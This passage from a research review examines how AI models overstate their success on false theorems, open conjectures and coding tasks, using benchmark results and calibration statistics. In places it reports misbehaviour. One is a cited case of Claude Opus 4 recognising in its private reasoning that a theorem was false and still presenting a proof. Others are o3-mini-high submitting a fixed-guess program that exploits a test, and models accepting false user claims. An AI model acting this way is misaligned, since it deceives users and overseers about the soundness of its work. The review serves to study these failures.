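Most models "proved" the false version of a problem much more often when they could not solve the original, so the risk is greatest where users most need help. But GPT-5 still "proved" the false version of more than a fifth of the problems it could solve. The split between solved and unsolved problems is approximate, because a small grading model judged whether the models' proofs of the original problems were correct.

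Petrov and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence could help avoid false proofs. Two Qwen models answered each problem 16 times and gave a confidence number each time. The researchers then kept either the most confident or the least confident response. Only keeping Qwen3-235B's least confident response helped noticeably, lowering its failure rate by 6.4 points. High confidence therefore did not indicate that the model had detected the flaw.

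Models were even less critical when the false theorem appeared to be their own. The researchers asked a model to propose a new theorem, replaced its reply with a false theorem from the test, and then asked it to prove that theorem. Failure rates rose by up to 15.6 points.

The BrokenArXiv test in *Beyond Benchmarks* uses harder material. It takes results from the abstracts of mathematics papers posted in the previous month and changes each one so that it contradicts the original. The February to April 2026 versions contain 87 statements. The prompt is "Try to prove the following statement", followed by the false claim. A response gets full credit if it identifies the statement as false or admits that it cannot prove it. It gets half credit if it silently changes the statement to one that no longer contradicts the original result and proves that instead. It gets no credit if it claims to prove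 the statement as given, or if its silent change still contradicts the original result.

| Model | USAMO 2026 (%) | BrokenArXiv (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2 | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 4.5 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6 | 9.2 |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs but lost more than 60% of the credit on BrokenArXiv's false statements. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the olympiad score rose by 3 points and the BrokenArXiv score by 34. This is the clearest sign in these results that false claims can fall by much more than errors. However, the comparison covers only two models from one company, and the olympiad score had little room to rise.

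Some false proofs depend on a single invented fact. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which collects expert reviews of university-level proofs, includes an algebra problem whose statement is wrong. o3-deep-research supplied a proof that relied on the false claim that K[x, y], the set of polynomials in two variables, is a principal ideal domain, meaning that every ideal in it consists of the multiples of a single polynomial. The ideal of polynomials with no constant term is a standard counterexample, because it contains x and y, and only constants divide both.

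GPT-5 Pro was given another false statement, this one about minimum spanning trees in networks. It recognised that the statement was false but then "proved" a different false claim.

### What an unhedged proof reveals

An unhedged proof does not by itself show overconfidence, because a model that gives a statement a 60% chance of being true could write the same proof as one that gives it 99%. The prompt also asks for a proof, so a model trained to follow instructions or rewarded for producing answers may supply its best attempt without estimating whether it succeeds. *Beyond Benchmarks* accepts part of this objection and describes BrokenArXiv as a measure of how models respond when users ask for proofs of possibly flawed claims.

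Changing the prompt makes a large difference. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check that a problem was correct before solving it, DeepSeek V3.1's failure rate fell by 34 points. *Beyond Benchmarks* tried a version of BrokenArXiv in which models had to say whether a statement was true or false and could disprove it. On the 56 false statements from March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8% under the usual prompt, but correctly rejected 60.7% when asked to choose between true and false.

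A model may even write a proof after working out that none exists. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, a thread on a forum for Lean users, quotes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. The model determined in its private reasoning that a theorem could not be true, then gave the user a plausible-looking proof without mentioning this. A measure of overconfidence based on the final text would wrongly count this misreporting as overconfidence.

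But the prompt cannot explain all the errors. BrokenArXiv gives full credit for admitting failure, and all the models received the same request, yet their scores range from 4.5% to 71.7%. Models also made many errors when explicitly asked to choose between true and false. The table shows how often three models classified original and altered statements correctly.

| Model | False statements rejected (%) | True statements accepted (%) |
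|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7 | 81.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 52.7 |

All three models did better on true statements, which *Beyond Benchmarks* takes as evidence of a bias towards accepting whatever the user presents. This interpretation is most convincing for Gemini. The other two scored so close to the 50% expected from guessing that they may have been unable to tell true statements from false ones.

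Asking models to check their work helped less consistently. *Beyond Benchmarks* let the same three models criticise and revise their attempts under the original prompt, with up to three attempts in total. Gemini's score rose from 13.8% to 34.8% and Step's from 7.1% to 27.8%, but GLM's rose by less than half a percentage point. The models usually tried to repair the flawed proof when they should have rejected the statement.

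These scores can be used to estimate how much a proof should raise a user's belief in a statement. Suppose half of the statements a user submits are true. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 4.5% means that at least 91% of its responses to false statements earned no credit. Even if it wrote a proof for every true statement, a proof would raise the chance that the statement was true from 50% to at most 52%. For GPT-5.5, the chance would rise to about 78% if the model proved every true statement and lost credit only for outright false proofs.

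## Open research problems: models' forecasts of their own success

Frontier models now solve most of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. The hardest tests are now problems that nobody has solved. An attempt on one of these can take days and cost hundreds of dollars, so a model that could forecast its own success would avoid a lot of wasted work. In a test on 87 open conjectures, a leading model gave itself an average 62% chance of success but solved only 10% of them. It may have been better at ranking the conjectures by how solvable they were, but the evidence is weak.

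### One hundred conjectures chosen by the model

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. They asked for conjectures that the model was at least 50% confident it could settle, by proof or counterexample, in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be little known and half moderately well known.

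On 12 August 2026, before starting work, the model stated its confidence for each conjecture, between 50% and 99%. Several copies of the model then worked on all 100 conjectures until 1 September, with access to the web and calculation software. A separate copy had to check each claimed solution before the researchers accepted it.

The researchers excluded 13 entries from the main analysis. Eight conjectures were already solved when the model gave its forecasts. The model had solved two while preparing the list, and other people had solved six, five of which the model wrongly described as open. Three more entries did not pose a clear true-or-false question.

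The last two entries left out a condition that the original conjectures needed, and the model's answers relied on the omission. One was about an equation containing a determinant raised to a power a. The conjecture was that, for a outside a certain range, only quadratic functions could satisfy the equation together with some other conditions. The model chose a = 0 and gave this function, which is not quadratic:

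f(x, y) = ½(x² + y²) + x⁴

Any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so at a = 0 the equation holds for every function the conjecture allows. The model had disproved the conjecture as written but had not addressed the version its authors intended.

These are the results for the other 87 conjectures:

| Forecast (%) | Conjectures | Mean forecast (%) | Number solved | Share solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
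| 50–59 | 42 | 52.5 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 60–69 | 19 | 62.1 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 70–79 | 17 | 72.4 | 3 | 17.6 |
| 80–89 | 8 | 82.5 | 3 | 37.5 |
| 90–99 | 1 | 90.0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 87 | 61.7 | 9 | 10.3 |

The forecasts implied about 54 solutions, six times as many as the model found. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 51.3%, the same as the confidence gap, because the forecasts were too high in every band. The Brier score was 0.351 and the AUROC was 0.714. The exclusions hardly affect the gap, which is 49 points with all 100 entries included and 13 of them counted as solved.

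### Reductions mistaken for proofs

Khaitan and colleagues found that the model was repeatedly confident it had a full proof when it had only a plausible reduction. A reduction shows that a conjecture follows from some other statement, which still needs its own proof.

For example, the model gave an 85% chance of proving that a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid has index four, meaning that there are four independent ways to deform it that reduce its area. It showed that this is true if two quantities have the right signs, but it could not prove that they do. Its attempt at the only conjecture with a 90% forecast also left a set of inequalities that it could not prove. Numerical evidence was of limited help with such gaps. In some problems, a quantity had the right sign wherever the model computed it but shrank towards zero at the edge of the range.

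The model was less overconfident after working on the conjectures than before. It recorded the catenoid result as a reduction and did not claim to have solved any of the 75 conjectures that remained open. The study does not report how many claimed solutions the reviewing copies rejected, so it is unclear whether the copies that did the mathematics identified their own failures.

The nine successes also come with machine-checked proofs in Lean. Lean's mathematical library does not yet cover much of geometric analysis, so these proofs often assume a geometric fact, and Lean checks only the rest of the argument. The abstract mentions such assumptions for "a couple of questions", but the appendix lists them for eight of the nine successes.

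Lean also cannot verify that a formal statement matches the original conjecture, so the researchers had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the translation with the source. This comparison revealed two conditions missing from earlier drafts, and the researchers restored them.

If any of the nine solutions rested on a false assumption or was already in the literature, the model would look more overconfident. The effect would be small, because even a success rate of zero would add only 10 points to the gap.

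### What the forecasts were worth

This table compares the Brier score of the model's forecasts with those of four alternatives:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model's own forecasts | 0.351 |
| Always 61.7%, the model's mean forecast | 0.356 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Always 10.3%, the share solved | 0.093 |
| Model's own forecasts, each lowered by 51.3 points | 0.087 |

Giving every conjecture a 50% chance would have scored better than the model's forecasts. The constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored better still, but choosing that number required hindsight. Lowering all the model's forecasts by the same amount, also chosen with hindsight, scores slightly better than the constant. The differences between the model's forecasts therefore contained some information, but not much.

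The AUROC suggests a more useful ranking, but it is based on only nine successes. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.52, barely above chance, to 0.91.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the nine successes were not independent. Two came from one argument about magnetic fields on curved spaces, and three from linked calculations about surfaces. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled the conjectures in related groups, the interval widened to 0.41–0.91, which includes chance. Eight of the nine successes were also in the less well-known half of the list, and the ninth had a forecast of 50%, the lowest the model could give.

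The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. If the forecasts had carried no information, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time. The researchers conclude in the study's main text that working only on the highest-rated conjectures would have used computing time more efficiently, but they retract much of this in the appendix because they did not record how much effort went into each conjecture. If high forecasts led the model to work harder on those conjectures, the extra effort could partly explain its higher success rate on them.

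Uneven or insufficient effort could also have made the model look more overconfident than it was. The forecasts were for one or two focused sessions, but the original list described work lasting several weeks, and the study does not specify the prompts or the number of attempts. The model might have solved more in a longer campaign. Still, it would have needed 45 more solutions to match its forecasts. Even if it had solved twice as many conjectures, the gap would have been about 41 points.

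### Choosing problems by one's own estimate

Because the model chose the conjectures itself, it may solve fewer than it forecast even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose a model considers 1,000 open problems and has a 10% chance of solving each one. Its estimates are noisy, so it gives 55% to 100 of the problems and 5% to the other 900. Its mean estimate is 10%, which matches its true chance of success. But if it lists only the problems it gave at least 50%, its mean forecast will be 55% and it will solve about 10% of them.

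Choosing problems by a model's forecasts can't make a calibrated model look overconfident, whereas the filtering of questions for Humanity's Last Exam can. A calibrated model solves 55% of the problems to which it gives a 55% chance, whether or not anyone looks at the rest. Choosing the problems with the highest forecasts only exposes estimates that were already too high, by collecting them in one place.

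The request for exactly 100 conjectures may have made the overconfidence worse. If the model knew of only 20 that it had an even chance of solving, it would have had to inflate its estimates for the other 80 to complete the list. Almost half of its forecasts in the main analysis were below 60%, close to the 50% minimum, which would fit this explanation. The minimum also affects the gap between the model's forecasts and its results, which would have been at least 40 points for any list of which it solved 10%.

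The study therefore shows that mathematicians should not rely on the model's forecasts of which open problems it will probably solve. The model's overconfidence might not be 51 points on problems that somebody else chose. Researchers could test this by giving the model a fixed list of problems and letting it state any probability from 0% to 100%.

### Claimed and correct solutions

Few other projects have asked models for forecasts on open problems, but several have recorded how many solutions a system claimed and how many proved correct. News of individual successes can't provide these figures, because people announce solutions far more often than failed attempts. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of such announcements, warns against treating its list as a definitive count of the open problems AI has solved.

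The comparison here uses four projects that started from a known list of problems:

- Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a system built on Google's Gemini on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A website run by Thomas Bloom listed them as open.
- Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, tested two versions of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, on the first ten problems from First Proof. This project collects problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published.
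- *First Proof Second Batch* tested four systems on ten new problems of the same kind.
- Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026.

The table adds the study of geometric analysis, with the 92 conjectures that were open when the model gave its forecasts.

| System and problems | Attempts | Solutions claimed | Solutions that held | How the system could report failure |
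|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Erdős problems | 700 | 212 | 13 | A verifier withheld weak solutions |
| Aletheia A, First Proof | 10 | 6 | 4 | "No solution found" or no output |
| Aletheia B, First Proof | 10 | 6 | 5 | "No solution found" or no output |
| Four systems, First Proof second batch | 40 | 39 | At most 24 | By admitting that a proof was partial |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | Not reported | 2 | Only by reaching the budget limit |
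| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, geometric analysis | 92 | 11 | 9 | By recording the problem as open |

### Erdős problems and the limits of a verifier

In the Gemini study, a verifier that checked proofs in ordinary mathematical language withheld about 70% of the attempts. Experts could grade 200 of the 212 solutions it let through. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 solved the problem as Erdős intended. The other 50 answered a different reading of the question, much as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra did when it set a to zero. A system's confidence in its proof can therefore be justified even when its claim to have solved the problem is wrong.

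Feng and colleagues classed five of the 13 as seemingly novel and traced the other eight to existing literature. They concluded that these problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than hard. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a similar assessment of solutions that GPT-5.2 Pro produced in January 2026. One of the "open" problems had appeared in a 2012 Chinese test for choosing the national olympiad team. High confidence on such a problem may be justified, but it is weak evidence of how a model would estimate its chances on a truly unsolved one.

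### Aletheia's abstentions

Aletheia also has a verifier, and its developers designed the system to withhold solutions it can't support, because experts have little time to check them. On First Proof, both versions attempted all ten problems and returned solutions to the same six. For the other four, they either wrote "No solution found" or ran out of time. These outcomes should count differently as evidence of self-knowledge, because a system that writes "No solution found" has rejected its own work, while one that runs out of time may have been working on an argument it would have accepted.

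Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia solved six of ten problems, with no failures among the preferred solutions. But this counts only the better of two solutions to each problem, which the team chose using its own expertise. Together, the two versions of Aletheia claimed 12 solutions. Experts judged nine of them correct, though they split five to two on one of the nine because some steps lacked detail. Some of the experts had ties to Google.

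The most informative failure was on problem 7. Aletheia A's argument relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, but didn't establish the finiteness condition that the rule needs. In a final check, Gemini rated the solution as fixable and revised it, but the fatal error remained. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used the same proof to test a checking agent, and reports that GPT-5.4 had difficulty formulating a precise disproof, partly because counterexamples are hard to find online. If a model can't identify why a step fails, asking it to check its own work may not lower its confidence.

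Nine correct claims out of 12 is far better than 13 out of 200, and Aletheia had improved since the Erdős study, which used an earlier version. But every First Proof problem also had a known proof of at most five pages, whereas many Erdős problems may be beyond any current system. This difference in difficulty alone can change how often a claim is correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of flawed ones. If the system produces a correct proof for half of the problems, 82% of the accepted proofs will be correct. If it produces one for only 2% of the problems, just 8% of the proofs accepted by the same verifier will be correct.

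Overconfidence is a serious obstacle to relying on a model's judgement at the limit of its ability. As problems get harder, a verifier must accept fewer flawed proofs to be reliable.

### Systems told not to give up

The four systems in First Proof's second batch submitted 39 of a possible 40 solutions, and a technical fault prevented the other. At least 15 of the 39 failed review. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed. The other three had none, which accounts for at least 11 of the failures, and referees rejected at least four more solutions to problems 1 to 3. All four systems submitted an answer to problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, although none had made substantial progress on it.

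Not all 15 should be treated as overconfident claims. Momus, a system from Princeton, described its solution to problem 2 as only partial. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro discouraged such an admission with the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". As with the olympiad proofs, submissions made under such a prompt are poor evidence of how confident the model was, and Aletheia's record suggests that there would have been fewer of these submissions if the model had been allowed to abstain.

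### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom required solutions in Lean, which avoided the problem of judging written proofs. A model had one attempt, $300 and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove each conjecture. Bloom chose conjectures that he thought would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. GPT-6 Astra's other 66 attempts reached the spending limit without a verified solution. Lean kept false proofs out of the score, but it could not improve the model's ability to judge its chances. The models had no option to stop early and report failure, so these results can't show whether GPT-6 Astra recognized that it was making no progress. Adamczewski and Bloom also don't report how many proofs Lean rejected.

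Even with formal checking, people can disagree about what counts as a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier search of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. It settled nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. In another case, the answer depended on which definition of density Erdős had meant.

In the study of geometric analysis, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved nine of the 87 conjectures in the main analysis of its own list, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family, solved none of Bloom's 68. This could mean that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was fairly good at finding tractable problems and bad only at estimating how tractable they were. But the conjectures on its list were less prominent, and it worked under different conditions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

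In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra usually either solved a conjecture every time or failed every time. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more in only some attempts. Of the remaining 63 conjectures, the researchers tried 56 between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. For most of these conjectures, an accurate forecast would be close to 0% or 100%. The many forecasts of 50% to 60% in the study of geometric analysis would be accurate only if the model often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next.

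Accurate forecasts would save money. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000, and a model that could correctly rule out half of the problems in advance would halve that. Researchers could test this by asking models for a probability before each attempt on Bloom's list. The models did not choose the problems on that list, and every attempt has the same budget. With only two successes, researchers could not measure how well a model distinguishes the conjectures it will solve from those it won't, but they could see whether it expected to solve 3% of them or 60%.

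## New programming problems and long coding tasks

Models' forecasts of their own success are easy to check in programming, because running a program against a set of tests quickly shows whether it works. In most of the studies described here, models expected to succeed much more often than they did. However, the largest study of these forecasts used tasks that newer models may have seen in training, and benchmarks built from new problems often record whether the code works but not the model's forecast.

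### How coding tests avoid contamination

LiveCodeBench collects contest problems with their release dates, so researchers can score a model on only those released after its training cutoff. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *LiveCodeBench Pro* that a model with web access may still find published solutions while it works. They add that many of LiveCodeBench's problems come from LeetCode, a practice site whose problems are easier and more prone to contamination, and that some of LiveCodeBench's tests accept wrong programs.

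The LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark collects problems while contests are running, before any solutions or hints appear online. By 25 April 2025 it had 584 problems, from sources including the contest website Codeforces and the main international contests for university students (ICPC) and school students (IOI). Before each contest, expert testers try to get wrong programs past each problem's tests. On Codeforces, other users can also submit inputs that expose a wrong program, and the site adds these inputs to the tests.

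Choosing problems by date doesn't keep their difficulty constant. In the latest contests, the rating of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to about 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points. Contamination of the older problems could explain these drops, but Zheng and colleagues suggest that organisers may have started choosing problems that models do badly on, to deter cheating. If so, new contest problems are selected for being hard for models, as the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were.

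For larger tasks, SWE-bench gives an agent a software project and an issue, which describes a problem with the project, then runs hidden tests on the agent's patch (its changes to the code). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists three similar projects as sources of post-cutoff tasks: SWE-bench-Live, SWE-MERA and SWE-rebench. Such sources must keep adding tasks, because a task stops being new once developers train on it. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) lists SWE-rebench as a source of training tasks and studies a dataset of 51,000 tasks, some of which come from SWE-rebench.

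Researchers can also collect confidence scores on problems with known release dates. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), which trains models to report their confidence more accurately, evaluates them on 279 problems from version 5 of LiveCodeBench and 131 from version 6. Comparing a model's scores on problems released before and after its training cutoff would isolate the effect of novelty better than the studies below do, although the problems would still differ in difficulty.

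### Wrong programs with confident explanations

LiveCodeBench Pro divides problems by their Codeforces rating, which is the rating of a contestant who would have an even chance of solving them. Hard problems have ratings above 3000 and defeat more than 99.9% of participants. These are the shares that four of the models solved on their first attempt:

| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
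| o4-mini-high | 83.1 | 53.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4 | 25.4 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 77.5 | 16.9 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 20 models solved a hard problem. The results are from spring 2025, and models have since improved so much on other hard tests that these scores are not a reliable guide to the limits of current models.

According to the abstract, models often generate "confidently incorrect justifications" for their programs. This describes how the explanations read and does not measure calibration, because the models were prompted for a C++ program but not for a confidence number.

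Experts also compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from human contestants of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. It also submitted 45 more programs that failed even the sample inputs printed in the problem. The humans could run their programs before submitting them and o3-mini could not, so some of these failures reflect a lack of tools.

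Some failures came with a clear warning. In one problem, a program had to find a hidden expression through a series of queries. o3-mini-high's response described the full solution as "extremely challenging" and gave a program that printed the expression if someone supplied it and otherwise output a fixed guess. The program was useless in a contest, and Zheng and colleagues class it as an attempt to exploit the test, but it was labeled a fallback in both the explanation and the code comments.

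### Forecasts before short tasks

Barkan and colleagues asked models to state in advance how confident they were of solving each of the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench. They told each model that it might have to solve the problem later and that a failure would be "a very costly mistake". The model then gave only a percentage.

Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate. The Claude family was the only one in which overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose. Most models were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. The Claude models also seemed to be improving at this, but most were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

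The researchers turned reasoning off for this experiment so that no model could solve a task before giving its estimate. They did this even for the newest models in the study, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the lack of a trend among GPT models doesn't show how well the newer ones would forecast with reasoning on.

### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues also kept reasoning off in their contract experiment, in which models could accept or decline nine tasks that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. If a model's chance of success is p, its expected profit from accepting is:

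p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = (2p − 1) × $1

A stated 80% chance of success implies an expected gain of 60 cents per contract. If the true chance is 50%, the expected gain is zero. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 over all nine.

The researchers used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, so that every model had the same 50% chance of success. They built all 512 possible sequences of nine tasks, each either solvable or unsolvable, and adjusted the selection for two models released later. The even split makes models look more overconfident at first. The tasks that every model failed are about 17% of BigCodeBench but half of the contracts, so even a model that was calibrated on the full benchmark would tend to expect too many successes.

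Models could correct for this as they saw their results. The prompt told them that past failures on accepted contracts meant they had been overconfident. After eight contracts, every model's average estimate for the ninth was still above 50%.

Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, nevertheless earned more as they went along, mainly by declining more contracts. They became only slightly better at identifying the tasks they could solve. A model can earn more by declining the contracts in which it has least confidence, even if its ranking of them doesn't improve. Suppose a model is offered 100 contracts and can solve 50 of them. If it accepts them all, it earns nothing. If it accepts only the 50 in which it has most confidence, and 35 of those are solvable, it earns $20.

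The models also demanded a higher chance of success than the 50% needed to break even. If t is the lowest probability at which a model with total profit w accepts a contract, and u measures how much it values a given profit, then:

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If every dollar is worth the same to the model, the threshold t is 50%. All the models had higher thresholds, so they were averse to risk, which partly offset their overconfidence. For example, a model that states 75% confidence on tasks it solves half the time loses nothing from this error if it accepts only contracts for which its stated confidence is above 75%.

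### Estimates during long tasks

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues could leave reasoning on, because the tasks required many separate actions. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that professional developers had screened. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After every call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its patch. The researchers told each model that they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not its success at the task.

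All ten models were overconfident. On average, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting success, and some were worse.

The Sonnet models' estimates became better at separating successes from failures partway through the tasks, then worse. Their confidence at first rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. By the later steps, it had also risen on the failing tasks, and the estimates separated the two groups less well than at the start. Several Sonnet models then improved considerably when asked to reflect on the patch they had submitted.

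Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell as the work progressed. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose patches change an average of 107 lines across four files. A separate agent built on the same model read the record of the work at three points and estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way through (%) | Halfway (%) | Three-quarters (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
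|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67 | 63 | 47 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 80 | 67 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 27 |

Claude Opus 4.5's confidence gap went from 31 points to −10, so its mean estimate must have been about right at some point in between. But its estimates became worse at separating successes from failures. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and confidence dropped slightly more on the tasks Claude solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). Only Gemini's estimates became better at separating the two, though Gemini remained the most overconfident.

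The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the opposite trends. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent doing the work gave the estimates, and it may have treated each completed step as progress. Kaddour and colleagues had an observer give the estimates and told it to look for signs of confusion, which are easy to find in half-finished work. The models and tasks were also different. Until someone tests both kinds of estimate on the same runs, we shouldn't assume that either trend holds for coding agents in general.

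### Known flaws in SWE-bench Verified

BigCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified both date from 2024, so the newest models in Barkan and colleagues' study may have trained on their tasks and may therefore look less overconfident than they would on new ones. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study in which o3-mini could fix most issues from SWE-bench but did worse on issues from elsewhere. It also cites an analysis of 251 patches that an agent using GPT-4 wrote for the original SWE-bench, which found that the issue description contained the complete solution in about a third of the cases.

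Weak tests also hide overconfidence by passing wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites another study in which 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were wrong. At that rate, a model with a 65% pass rate would have solved only about 60% of the issues, and its true confidence gap would be about 5 points larger than measured.

Other tests have the opposite effect because they reject correct patches. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured frontier coding ability. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

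That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If a model had solved all of them and the tests had rejected every solution, its confidence gap would look 16 points larger than it was. The real effect is probably smaller, since no model is likely to have solved them all.

These errors make the exact size of each model's gap uncertain, but they are less likely to explain a change in confidence during the work, because the same tests determine the outcome at every step.

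### Judging a finished patch

Kaddour and colleagues also compared estimates made before any work with estimates made after reading a finished patch. In a third condition, they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Gap before work (points) | Gap after reading patch | Gap after looking for bugs | AUROC before work | AUROC after reading patch | AUROC after looking for bugs |
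|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 39 | 26 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 55 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the patch did not help any of the models distinguish successes from failures. Their AUROC was 2 to 9 points lower after they read the patch than before they started the task, though with only 100 tasks the individual differences are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task.

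Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. One patch that failed was meant to make a library catalogue's search return an additional book identifier. An ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The agent looking for bugs traced the data further, found that a later function would still leave out the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

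This kind of scrutiny helps users only if it lowers confidence more in bad patches than in good ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence about equally, by 12 points in bad patches and 11 in good ones. Simply rescaling the original estimates would have corrected the average better without the second review, which cost 52 cents per task instead of 23. Confidence fell by 16 points in bad patches and 8 in good ones for Claude, and by 18 and 5 for Gemini. These differences suggest that the review helped distinguish bad patches from good ones, but neither is statistically significant.

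Even after the search for bugs, the estimates had poor Brier scores. The best was Claude's 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that would come from giving every patch a 50% chance.

Models may also rate their own work higher than other models' work, but this can't explain the overconfidence in general. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% in its own patches and 91% in GPT-5.2-Codex's.

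*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined how models judge patches by other agents, using 35 sets of patches for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The judges wrongly accepted failed patches more often when few other agents had solved the same issue, and this held after adjusting for the agent and the software project. On any given issue, the judges also tended to wrongly accept failed patches more often when they came from agents with higher overall success rates. A better agent may therefore produce fewer wrong patches, but those can be harder to detect.

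*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) suggests that models that are better at programming aren't necessarily better at judging their own programs. It asked models to solve 235 very hard problems from past ICPC and IOI contests and to judge whether their solutions were correct. A version of GPT-4o had the best AUROC, 0.84, but solved only about 1% of the problems per attempt. The best solver, o4-mini, solved about 16% and had an AUROC of 0.63.

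GPT-4o's score comes from only about 16 correct programs, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.72 to 0.96. The whole interval is still above o4-mini's, but that may not mean GPT-4o was better at judging its own success. A weak model solves only the easiest problems, which may be easy to recognise, while a stronger model also solves some borderline problems, where success is harder to judge. The contests took place between 2010 and 2024, so this tests the models on hard problems rather than new ones.

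### Patches submitted without an estimate

Coding agents usually submit a patch without giving a probability that it is correct. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) compared how often agents submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the tests. Four models each attempted 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with five attempts per issue. The third column of the table is calculated from the first two.

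| Model | Runs that submitted a patch (%) | Runs that passed (%) | Failed runs that submitted a patch (%) | Issues with five failed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 65 | 91 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 44 | 100 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 50 | 40 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99 | 18 | 99 | 33 |

On the five issues for which Gemini never submitted a patch, it often seems to have been stuck in a loop until it ran out of steps. A detector for repeated commands flagged every case, and a rule that flagged runs close to the 250-step limit caught 80%. Mehta describes Gemini as failing "honestly, by abstaining", but this is too generous, because running out of steps is different from recognising that it had no solution.

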